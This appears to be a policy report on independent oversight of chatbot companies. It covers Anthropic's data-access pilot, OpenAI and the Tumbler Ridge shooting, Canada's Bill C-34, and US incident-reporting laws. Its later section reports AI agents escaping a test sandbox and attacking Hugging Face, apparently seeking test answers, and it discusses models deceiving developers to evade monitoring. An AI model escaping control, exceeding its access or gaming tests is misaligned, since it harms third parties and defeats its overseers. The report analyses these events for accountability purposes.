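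Stanford's rehearsal was brief. For each question, Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of a small Claude model. The two agreed 56 per cent of the time. The team then kept rewording the questions until the labels matched on all ten conversations. Ten out of ten sounds conclusive, but a question that the model answers correctly only 74 per cent of the time would still get a perfect score about once in twenty tries:

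0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

Repeatedly rewording the questions and testing them on the same ten conversations makes a perfect score even easier to reach, and ten new conversations would have been a fairer test. The team also ran its questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations but measured only how widely the answers spread over the available categories, a measure on which random labels would have scored very well.

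Even a thorough test on WildChat would not have been enough, because people use Claude differently. Tamkin and colleagues had already found that WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for image generators. Anthropic reports that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude data. For example, a question about whether the user is dissatisfied might work on requests for poems but cause every "that didn't fix the bug" to be labeled as a complaint. Anthropic responded by giving the teams written guidance on interpreting the results. Shao and colleagues expect a small number of errors, but they acknowledge that they could not validate their labels on Claude conversations, so they had no way to check that expectation.

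Anthropic's staff read every category before sharing any results. They altered or removed those that described how people had got around Claude's safeguards, to avoid spreading the techniques, and told each team what they had changed and why. According to Anthropic, they kept most of the categories that showed misuse. Shao and colleagues describe a broader cut, saying Anthropic removed conversations that did not comply with its usage policies. The loss was under 5 per cent in both accounts.

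A loss of that size hardly matters to a study of how people write emails or fix code, but it could matter a great deal to a study of rare harms. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal planning, and Stanford's 4.28 per cent is more than 28 times that figure. (OpenAI counted users and Anthropic counted conversations, so this compares only scale.) Nothing suggests that Anthropic hid results of this kind, but an outsider has to take its word for what the missing categories contained.

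Anthropic's decision to remove a question from Oxford's results is harder to judge. Anthropic strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading descriptions, and it may have been right. It explains in its guidance that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if asked to, and that the tool's descriptions tend to be uncharitable. Ordinary agreement with a user can be described as "uncritical sycophancy". But the Oxford team could not read the conversations to check this, and Anthropic made the decision even though its own product was being studied. It disclosed the removal in a footnote that does not say what the question was.

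Anthropic's right to protect confidential information seems to have hindered the teams little, presumably because statistics on how people use a chatbot reveal few trade secrets. It hindered METR, a non-profit, far more in another project. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected how well the report supported them. A study of how often Claude's safety filters fail would fall somewhere between these two cases, and it is hard to guess how much of it Anthropic would allow to be published.

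No team in the pilot set out to study suicide, psychosis or dependence on the chatbot. Anthropic says it did not steer the proposals according to how the results would make it look, and there is no particular reason to doubt this. But the promise that researchers may publish inconvenient findings has not yet been tested by one that could hurt the company in court or in the press.

### The privacy audit and what it may cost

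Before releasing the results, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, along with a description of the harms it wanted to prevent. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. They identified nobody and found no breach of the standard Anthropic had set. They did link one category to a popular open-source software project, because the category's description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that the audit assumed too weak an adversary. In tests on a local copy of the tool, they extracted private details from invented medical conversations.

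Anthropic plans to respond to the Imperial finding by substantially raising the minimum number of users in a category. This will protect people better but also hide more information. FDA added a warning to ticagrelor's label based on 27 cases. If 27 conversations in a sample pointed to the same unusual harm, they might fall below the minimum, and the tool would drop them or merge them into a vaguer category. Sample size is also a limit, since a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would turn up only two or three times in a sample of 250,000. Anthropic Insights is therefore much better suited to common patterns than to the rare, serious events that fill a drug regulator's database.

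Anthropic has published the results the three teams received, with the same redactions, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. Anyone can now repeat Stanford's calculations or look for patterns the teams missed. As with GSK's trial register, they can recombine the totals but cannot inspect the records behind them.

### Donation, company reports and direct access

*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, compared three ways to give researchers access to information on how people used AI companies' products. The companies gave researchers no such access at the time.

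| Route | How researchers learn about use | Main source of bias | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data donation | Users hand over their own conversations | Donors may differ from other users | Low, because each donor consents |
| Transparency reports | The company analyses its data and publishes statistics | The company picks the statistics and may not explain its methods | Low |
| Direct access | Researchers study the company's records, or the company runs their questions for them | Depends on which records and questions the company allows | High if researchers see conversations, lower if they see only totals |

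Donation gives researchers the full text of a conversation and lets them ask the donor about it. Two researchers at New York University argued for it in Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Red Teaming*. A chat log alone may not reveal much about its context. As Nicholas points out, a request for an email about an unpaid bill could come from a swindler or from someone dreading an awkward conversation. A donor can say which it was and report what happened afterwards, which the developer seldom knows.

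Nobody can measure how donors differ from other users, so researchers can't correct for the difference statistically. Researchers can collect donations without the company's help by asking people to install a browser extension, but these extensions are expensive to build, capture little from phones and may draw legal threats from the company. The New York University researchers want developers to make donation easy, partly because simpler procedures attract a more typical group of people. They see few privacy problems because a chatbot log contains no other users' posts. That seems too optimistic, because people tell chatbots about their partners, patients and colleagues, who have not consented.

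WildChat's users more or less donated their conversations, letting researchers collect and publish them in return for free access to ChatGPT. This may help explain why WildChat differs from ordinary traffic. The study of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them also depended on volunteers.

OpenAI's figures on users in crisis, which it published without error rates, are in effect a transparency report. Nicholas warns that companies can use such reports to serve their own interests. He suggests that companies ask specialists in fields such as health care and education which statistics would be useful, which would give people outside the company at least some say in the choice.

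In Anthropic's pilot, the company ran queries for outside researchers, which is the mildest form of direct access. At the other extreme, a court ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the news publishers suing it. The pilot exposed users far less than that. It also let outsiders choose the questions, which a transparency report does not. But Anthropic still analyzed data about its own product, as companies do in transparency reports but not in FDA's Sentinel.

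Donated conversations could fix some of the pilot's faults. Researchers could try out their questions on a few thousand conversations donated by Claude users, which would suit this better than WildChat because researchers could read them and they would come from Claude. Researchers could also compare the tool's labels with a careful human reading to get at least rough error rates. Donors would not be typical users, but that matters less for testing a label than for estimating how many people are in distress. Anthropic says it is exploring better ways for outsiders to develop their questions in advance, but does not say what they are.

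Anthropic believes the pilot was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. OpenAI had already worked with MIT in 2025 on the emotional effects of ChatGPT, but that was a joint project with OpenAI's own staff, so Anthropic's claim depends on the word "independent". Other AI providers have built similar tools for analysing conversations. Annamalai and colleagues tested Anthropic's because it was the only well-documented one that made strong privacy claims. A tool that outsiders can't examine is a poor basis for independent research, even if its owner lets them use it.

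The pilot rests on contracts that Anthropic offered to partners it chose, not on any legal right of access. Anthropic has not committed to repeating it on a larger scale. The company found the work slow and demanding, though computing was probably the smallest expense. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81 in 2024, and at that price 250,000 would cost about $122. Long lists of questions like Stanford's would multiply that figure, but the total would still be small for a company of Anthropic's size. Most of the burden came from repeated privacy, legal and manual reviews, which would grow with every new team. For now, Anthropic has posted a form where interested researchers can describe the study they would like to run.

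## Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. The victims were the attacker's mother and 11-year-old brother, five students and an educator. The attack injured about 25 others, according to police figures in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). In June 2025 OpenAI had banned an account belonging to the attacker for breaking ChatGPT's usage policy but had not told the police.

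Four months after the attack, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34. The bill would require large chatbot companies to report on their safety work. It would also let a new regulator order them to give data to researchers, who would no longer depend on an invitation like Anthropic's.

### What OpenAI knew and how the public found out

OpenAI's automated systems scan ChatGPT accounts for misuse, including signs that a user may be using it to further violence. They flagged the attacker's first account in June 2025. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that some of the company's safety staff had wanted to alert the police. OpenAI decided against it and only banned the account, and the attacker then opened a second one.

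In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI wrote that it might refer a case to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Under that test, a user can write about violence at length without being referred if reviewers see no sign of an imminent attack.

OpenAI has since changed its procedure and says it would report the first account if it discovered it today (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). It also says it has become better at detecting people who repeatedly break its rules. With these statements, OpenAI comes close to conceding that its old threshold was too high. But a dangerous account is much easier to recognise once everyone knows what its owner did. A more useful test would be to count how many other accounts from 2025 OpenAI would have reported to the police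 under the new procedure.

The public learned about the ban less than two weeks after the attack, but did not learn what the conversations contained until 24 September. That day, the American magazine *Mother Jones* published an article by Mark Follman, who had read large parts of the attacker's ChatGPT history. The article does not disclose its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) reports that the details shocked British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma. Her reaction suggests that she had not known them either. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that OpenAI later lost a bid to keep the logs secret.

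Follman had also asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged the second account and, if so, how the company responded. Vennavally-Rao reports that OpenAI declined to answer any of his questions. The answer matters beyond this case because a ban achieves little if the same person can return unnoticed.

### The dispute over a duty to warn

The idea of a duty to warn comes from psychotherapy. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, even if this means breaking confidentiality.

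Tumbler Ridge is a strong example for supporters of a similar duty for chatbot companies. OpenAI thought the account bad enough to ban, and some of its staff wanted to call the police, who could have investigated the user. A ban limits what someone can do with the product but doesn't protect the people that person may intend to hurt. Nobody can show that a referral would have prevented the attack, but it would have given the police about eight months to act.

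A therapist, however, knows the patient and can ask what a remark meant. A reviewer at a chatbot company reads text from a stranger who may be planning a crime, writing a thriller or venting after a bad day. Some critics expect companies to report too much when in doubt. According to the Epoch Times article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, unclear obligations and heavy penalties would give companies a strong incentive to err on the side of caution once they become intermediaries between their users and the police.

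The number of referrals could be large even if companies rarely made them. Suppose that 10 million Canadians use a chatbot each week and that the company refers one in 100,000 of them:

10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100 referrals a week, or 5,200 a year

If ten of these people would otherwise have attacked somebody, the police would have to investigate 520 cases for each possible attacker. If the company relaxed its threshold and referred one user in 10,000, the police would receive 52,000 referrals a year. Even if that caught twice as many attackers, they would have to investigate 2,600 cases for each. These numbers are invented, but any real threshold involves the same trade-off. Whether 520 is too many depends on what the police do with a referral. A phone call does little harm, but sending armed officers to the door could be dangerous for someone in a psychiatric crisis. People who fear such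 a visit may also stop telling the chatbot about violent or suicidal thoughts, and then nobody can direct them to help.

Critics also object that private conversations would reach the police without a warrant. The Epoch Times article *The quiet expansion of state power over Canadians' digital lives* cites three Supreme Court of Canada decisions. In *Duarte* (1990) the court held that the government cannot use intermediaries to get information it could not lawfully demand itself. In *Spencer* (2014) it barred the police from obtaining a subscriber's details from an internet provider without a warrant, even if the provider was willing to hand them over. In *Marakah* (2017) it held that people who send text messages can still expect privacy when the messages are on someone else's phone.

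None of these cases quite settles the question for chatbots. In *Spencer* the police had asked for the information, whereas a company that reports a threat unprompted is not obviously acting for the state. The objection is stronger if the state tells companies what to look for and when to report it, and strongest if it punishes companies that don't comply.

This dispute concerns warnings about a person, which differ from safety reports about a product. A warning has to identify the user and reach the police quickly. A safety report describes how the chatbot behaved, and a regulator can usually assess it without the user's name, just as FDA's reviewers could assess the heart cases on ticagrelor without knowing who the patients were. If OpenAI had referred the account, the police would have known about one user, but outsiders would still not know how often ChatGPT handles such conversations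 badly or how many banned users come back. Even a very good quarterly report on violent conversations would not have led anyone to Tumbler Ridge. A legislature can require either without the other, and most of the objections to reporting users do not apply to reporting totals.

### What a chatbot company would have to report

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), as introduced on 10 June, deals mainly with the product. It would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media services and chatbots. The bill would cover chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as friendship or therapy, and have more users than a threshold the cabinet has yet to set. ChatGPT would almost certainly be covered. The cabinet could also add smaller chatbots that pose a significant risk.

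Under section 58, the company operating the chatbot must give the Commission a digital safety plan. The plan must include:

- the company's assessment of the risks, its measures against them and how well it thinks they work;
- the number of times users flagged harmful content or behaviour, and what the company did about it;
- its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and the number of notifications, with the agencies and circumstances;
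- the topics of any research that the company has conducted or commissioned on harm from the service, with a summary of the findings.

The company must also publish the plan, but it may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial or technical information. It must leave out the circumstances of police notifications.

The clause on research would address part of the complaint that OpenAI withholds unwelcome findings. If a company studied whether its chatbot worsened delusions, it would have to tell the Commission that the study existed and what it found. The clause covers psychological and physical harm, so it would not apply to the economic research that Tom Cunningham's complaint was about. The company would also write the summary itself, much as GSK wrote the trial summaries in its register.

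Section 42 of Bill C-34 requires social media companies to report the volume and type of harmful content on their services, including content they removed. Section 58 has no such requirement for chatbots, and the only count of harmful replies it expressly requires is the number of user flags. Like voluntary reports to FAERS, flags depend on someone noticing a problem and choosing to report it, and users are unlikely to flag harmful replies that they welcome.

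If the bill had been in force in June 2025, the user flags in the plan would not have included the attacker's account, because OpenAI's own systems flagged it. The notifications would not have included the case either, because the company did not notify the police. Section 58 would not clearly have required OpenAI to mention that its staff had considered a referral and disagreed about it. The Commission would have learned OpenAI's threshold and could have criticised it, but it probably would not have learned what happened when the company applied it.

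The words "if any" mean that a company without criteria for notifying the police can say it has none. Section 17 would require the Commission to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The section does not require the danger to be imminent, so the guidelines could recommend many more referrals than OpenAI's August 2025 policy did. Companies would not have to follow the guidelines, but section 128 requires a review of the law within three years of that section coming into force, and the minister must then recommend whether to make notification compulsory.

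The Commission might be able to impose this duty sooner. Section 52 requires companies to take any measures the Commission sets by regulation for when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. Read literally, those measures could include calling the police. A company would have a good argument against this reading, because the review would make little sense if the Commission could already impose the duty. It would also be odd if a section 52 regulation could go further than the guidelines, since the Commission must consult the Privacy Commissioner before issuing the guidelines but not before making the regulation.

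Under the firmer duty in section 51, a chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff if the user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or to kill or seriously injure someone. The duty does not involve the police. Under section 12, nothing in the bill requires companies to search proactively for harmful content, but a chatbot can hardly comply with section 51 unless it checks what every user writes.

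### What researchers could obtain

The Government of Canada (2026) describes the bill's scheme for researchers as a "privacy-preserving process". An organisation first asks the Commission for accreditation. Its main purpose must be research or education, and its work must relate to the aims of the law. Individuals cannot apply, and a magazine such as *Mother Jones* would presumably not qualify.

Each company must attach to its plan an inventory of the electronic data it used to prepare most of the plan, and an accredited organisation can see this inventory. The organisation picks data from it and sends the Commission a description of its project and of how it will protect the data. The Commission can then order the company to give the named researchers access. The company can ask the Commission to change or cancel the order if it cannot comply or if complying would cause undue hardship. These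 would be vetted researchers, as in the European Union's scheme for large online platforms, because a public body would choose them rather than the company.

But section 58(1)(m) leaves the content of conversations between the chatbot and its users out of the inventory, and it does not require companies to list the data behind their own research on harm. A researcher could read a summary of a company's study of delusional users and have no right to see the figures it is based on.

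The remaining data could still be valuable. If a company used the error rates of its suicide detector to judge how well its safeguards work, it would have to list them, and researchers could request them. OpenAI's October 2025 figures did not include these error rates. Researchers might also obtain the detector's flags, with dates and model versions, and recalculate the published rates. But they could not read the conversations to check whether the flags were right, which was also the main weakness of Anthropic's pilot.

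The Commission could fill some of the gaps by regulation, because section 58 lets it require more information in the plan. Companies must also inventory the data they use to prepare the plan. If the Commission required the rate of harmful replies in a random sample of conversations, for example, the inventory would include the reviewers' labels for that sample. Researchers would still not have access to the conversations themselves unless Parliament changed the bill.

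| Information | Commission | Accredited researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks, safeguards and user flags | In the plan | Published plan, and the listed data by order | Published plan, without confidential parts |
| Circumstances of police notifications | In the plan | No | No |
| The company's own research on harm | Summary in the plan, and data on demand | Published summary | Published summary, without confidential parts |
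| Conversations | On demand, if needed to check compliance | No | No |

### Whether the Commission could read conversations

The last row of the table depends on powers unrelated to the plan. Section 73 lets the Commission summon witnesses and compel them to produce any documents it considers necessary, as a superior court can. Section 80 lets an inspector require anyone to hand over information they hold if the inspector considers it necessary for checking compliance. The inspector doesn't need a warrant or consent to demand information, but does need one or the other to enter a building.

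Neither section mentions conversations, but other parts of Bill C-34 suggest that the Commission could obtain them. Section 71, on complaints about social media posts, lets the Commission request information "other than personal information". Sections 73 and 80 contain no such exception. Section 114 also sets rules for how the Commission handles any user messages and chatbot replies it receives. The Commission must treat them as confidential if the company has agreed with the user to keep them confidential, but it may disclose them if it finds that disclosure is relevant and in the public interest.

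To check whether a chatbot really ends the conversation when users talk about suicide, a Commission inspector could therefore demand a random sample of conversations, including ones the company had not flagged, and count the cases it had missed. No outsider has done this with OpenAI or Anthropic. The inspector's power covers anyone who holds the information, so if a small firm built a companion app on OpenAI's model, the inspector could ask OpenAI for any records it kept of the app.

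The conversations must still exist, however. Section 41 requires a social media company that takes down content inciting violence to preserve it for a year, but the bill contains no equivalent rule for chatbots. Section 25 only requires companies to keep the records needed to show whether they comply, and the Commission may decide by regulation which records they must keep and for how long. Unless the Commission requires them to keep a sample of ordinary conversations, companies could routinely delete the evidence.

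### The privacy objections

The power that would make the Commission an effective check on companies is also its greatest threat to users' privacy. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, raises objections to the monitoring of conversations and their disclosure to the police (JCCF, 2026). It bases them on section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects people against unreasonable search or seizure.

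The government tabled a Charter Statement on the bill on 19 October. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists section 8 among the main rights the bill engages. Under its test, a law that authorises a search must strike an appropriate balance between privacy and the state's interest, and must intrude no more than reasonably necessary. Geist (2026), in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill*, writes that most of the statement repeats the one for Bill C-63, an earlier online harms bill. Geist, who writes on technology law and opposes Bill C-34's age limit for social media, finds the statement's defence of that limit weak.

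The bill gives the government a fairly good answer on warnings to the police, because companies would have no express duty to report anybody and the Commission would have to take account of privacy in its guidelines. The answer on section 80 is weaker. An inspector could demand intimate conversations without asking a judge, and the section would not require the inspector to accept totals or a sample without names when these would be enough. Canadian courts generally allow regulators more freedom with business records than they allow the police in criminal investigations, but a person's account of a suicidal night is more private than an ordinary business record.

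The text also gives some support to the fear that companies will overreact. Under section 32, social media companies need not take measures that unreasonably limit users' expression. Section 49, which sets the corresponding duty for chatbots, has no such exception. A company worried about a penalty could make its chatbot refuse to discuss violence or self-harm at all, which would be a loss to novelists and people who need to talk about these subjects.

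According to privacylawyer.ca, another bill, C-36, would turn the new regulator into a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. The body that can demand chat logs would apparently also be responsible for protecting personal data.

### Orders, penalties and the bill's progress

If the Commission has reasonable grounds to believe that a company is breaking the law, section 81 lets it order the company to take, or stop taking, any measure to ensure compliance. For example, it could order a company to lower the threshold at which its chatbot offers crisis help, or to fix safeguards that fail in long conversations. Filing the order with the Federal Court would make it enforceable like the court's own orders. The Commission might also be able to make a company withdraw a model. The wording of section 81 is broad enough, but a court might require the Commission to show that nothing milder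 would work. The Commission could not order a company to report a user to the police unless a regulation already required such reports.

The Commission must suspect a breach before it can act, whereas FDA can order a label change without suspecting one. The difference may be small in practice, because chatbot companies must take "adequate" measures against harmful content and behaviour, and good evidence that users are being harmed would also be evidence that the measures are inadequate. But Section 81 sets no timetable, so a dispute could last much longer than the roughly 90 days FDA's procedure allows.

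The Commission could impose a penalty of up to $10 million (Canadian) or 3 per cent of a company's gross global revenue, whichever is greater. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Disobeying an order, obstructing an inspector or making a misleading statement to the Commission can also be a criminal offence, with a fine of up to $20 million or 5 per cent of revenue, again whichever is greater. For a company with revenue of $20 billion:

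3% × $20 billion = $600 million

5% × $20 billion = $1 billion

A company can avoid a penalty by showing that it took due care to prevent the violation. Even so, these maximum penalties are far higher than the $1.5 million that NHTSA fined Cruise for incomplete crash reports. But they would not apply to a company whose only failing was to ignore the guidelines on notifying the police.

Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, counts roughly 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to the cabinet and to a Commission that does not yet exist. One member of Parliament defended this by saying that a bill settling every issue would run to 1,500 pages, which Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, calls implausible. The open questions about data access include who qualifies for accreditation and what companies must keep.

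The House of Commons began its second-reading debate on 21 October, and the heritage committee started hearings in November. By 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The minister, Marc Miller, said he was open to changes. MediaPolicy.ca doubts that he means it, and the governing Liberals have the majority to reject any amendment.

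Much of the argument has been about social media. *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026) describes testimony on the ban on accounts for under-16s, online hate and the number of issues left to regulation. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary asked the committee to require safety plans to explicitly address addictive design, recommendation systems, content moderation and interactive safeguards. *OpenMedia to CHPC* (Schuler) reports that the digital-rights group OpenMedia wants a more independent Commission and protection of users' rights in the plans. Neither proposal would give researchers the data behind companies' own studies or settle when the Commission may read conversations. If the bill passes, its provisions will take effect only on dates the cabinet chooses.

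## California's and New York's duties to report AI incidents

Canada's bill is still before Parliament, but California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required AI developers to report certain accidents to the state since 1 January 2026. New York has enacted a similar law that takes effect a year later. Both laws cover rare, very serious events. Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to report a yearly statistic about suicide.

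### Which developers and which events

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only the large ones must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and only they face fines under the act.

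The computing threshold is a rough guide to what a model can do. The act encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving capable models trained with less computing power than the threshold, but does not require them to.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

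The event that a developer must report is called a critical safety incident, and it can take four forms:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke this.

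The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. FDA's 15-day deadline for drug companies also starts only when the company finds out about the event. If an AI incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### What the state receives and what it will publish

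A report to Cal OES gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. The act does not require logs or any measure of how much people use the model. Members of the public can file reports through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

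Large developers must also send Cal OES confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. The summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model in its own research long before releasing it. They are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer picks.

None of this material is open to public-records requests. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but they must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. LAist's *Scared of artificial intelligence?* points out that readers will not learn which models were involved. The report must also leave out anything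 that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

So few companies train models of this size that even an anonymous account of a distinctive accident could identify the developer. Cal OES will have to choose between detail and anonymity, and if there are only two or three incidents, the totals will be nearly useless. NHTSA, by contrast, names the company in the crash reports it publishes every month.

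Outsiders may be unable to detect an incident inside a company, so employees may be the best safeguard against the company failing to report it. SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish "covered employees" who disclose a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This protection is strong, but it covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The act does not protect disclosures to journalists.

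A large developer that fails to report, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own published plan faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Canada's bill would allow at least 3 per cent.

### Three events under the definitions

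A company would probably not have to report a shooting by a user whose account it had flagged for violence. The Tumbler Ridge attack killed or injured about 33 people, below the threshold of more than 50. A worse attack would probably not qualify either, because the definition of catastrophic risk requires the model to do one of three things, and talking to a person who then shoots people is none of them. Such a shooting also involves no theft of the model's weights or loss of control over it. The 24-hour rule applies only once there is a critical safety incident, so it does not require a company to warn the police about a threatening user.

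If conversations about suicide rose sharply after a company updated its chatbot, SB 53 would not require the company to report it. In drug safety, such a rise would be a signal, and a regulator would want to hear of it at once. Even if the update contributed to more than 50 deaths, they would have happened separately over weeks or months, and the act covers only harm from a single incident. A bereaved family's lawyer might argue that a chatbot which encourages suicide against its developer's wishes is out of control. That argument is possible because the act doesn't define loss of control, but the company could reasonably reply that it can still retrain or withdraw the model.

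In the third case, an AI system gets out of a test environment and disrupts equipment at a clinic, injuring one patient. The developer must report this because the threshold of 50 people does not apply when loss of control causes an injury. It has 15 days to do so in California, or 24 hours if the system is still running and could kill or seriously injure someone else.

| Event | Must the developer report it? | Deciding point |
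|---|---|---|
| A user with a flagged account shoots 33 people | No | Too few victims, and a person carried out the attack |
| Conversations about suicide rise after an update | No | No single incident, and the developer still controls the model |
| Loss of control injures one person | Yes | One bodily injury is enough |

New York uses the same definitions, so the same conclusions apply there. Both laws therefore leave out harms that build up over many private conversations, which are the harms chatbot companies have most often been sued over.

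### The Hugging Face attack and the Attorney General's lawsuit

A loss of control of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, tested SB 53 in its first year. In July 2026 about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attack lasted about two and a half days. The agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, and they had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test. The agents gained access to five customer datasets.

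*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. This is a fair reading of the law. Control was lost, but apparently nobody was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk "materialises" only when enormous damage actually occurs, though one could argue that it also materialises when an attack that might have done enormous damage does only a little.

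The clause on deception gives a better argument for a report. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that provoke deception might not apply. But OpenAI, as the developer, would be the first to judge whether the agents had deceived it or merely got past its controls, and whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If it decided against reporting, Cal OES might never learn that the incident might have qualified.

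According to Pho, bill author Scott Wiener thinks California should have kept SB 1047, the broader measure that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI asked the state in August to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards".

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery is of little use if the developer isn't monitoring for incidents. The FDA can at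 least inspect drug companies' records.

The complaint also says that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. If so, most of the undisclosed incidents presumably fell outside SB 53 for the same reason as the Hugging Face attack. The figure became public because the Attorney General opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th.

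Bonta wants court orders to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair-competition law. At that rate, it would take 400 violations by one defendant to equal SB 53's maximum for a single violation:

$1,000,000 ÷ $2,500 = 400

The total depends on how the court counts violations. The orders could matter more than the money, since they could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

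An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that California's suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July. At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm ChatGPT had allegedly done to children and adults.

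It is hard to tell how well the reporting duty worked in 2026. The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot count them until Cal OES publishes its first yearly report. Even then, they cannot compare the reported incidents with those that companies decided not to report.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments aligned the act's main definitions with California's, including the computing threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold.

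New York's deadline is much tighter than California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. The second condition prevents a company from postponing the deadline by continuing its internal investigation. California's wording, "within 15 days of discovering", leaves a company more room to say that it suspected an incident but had not yet discovered one. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

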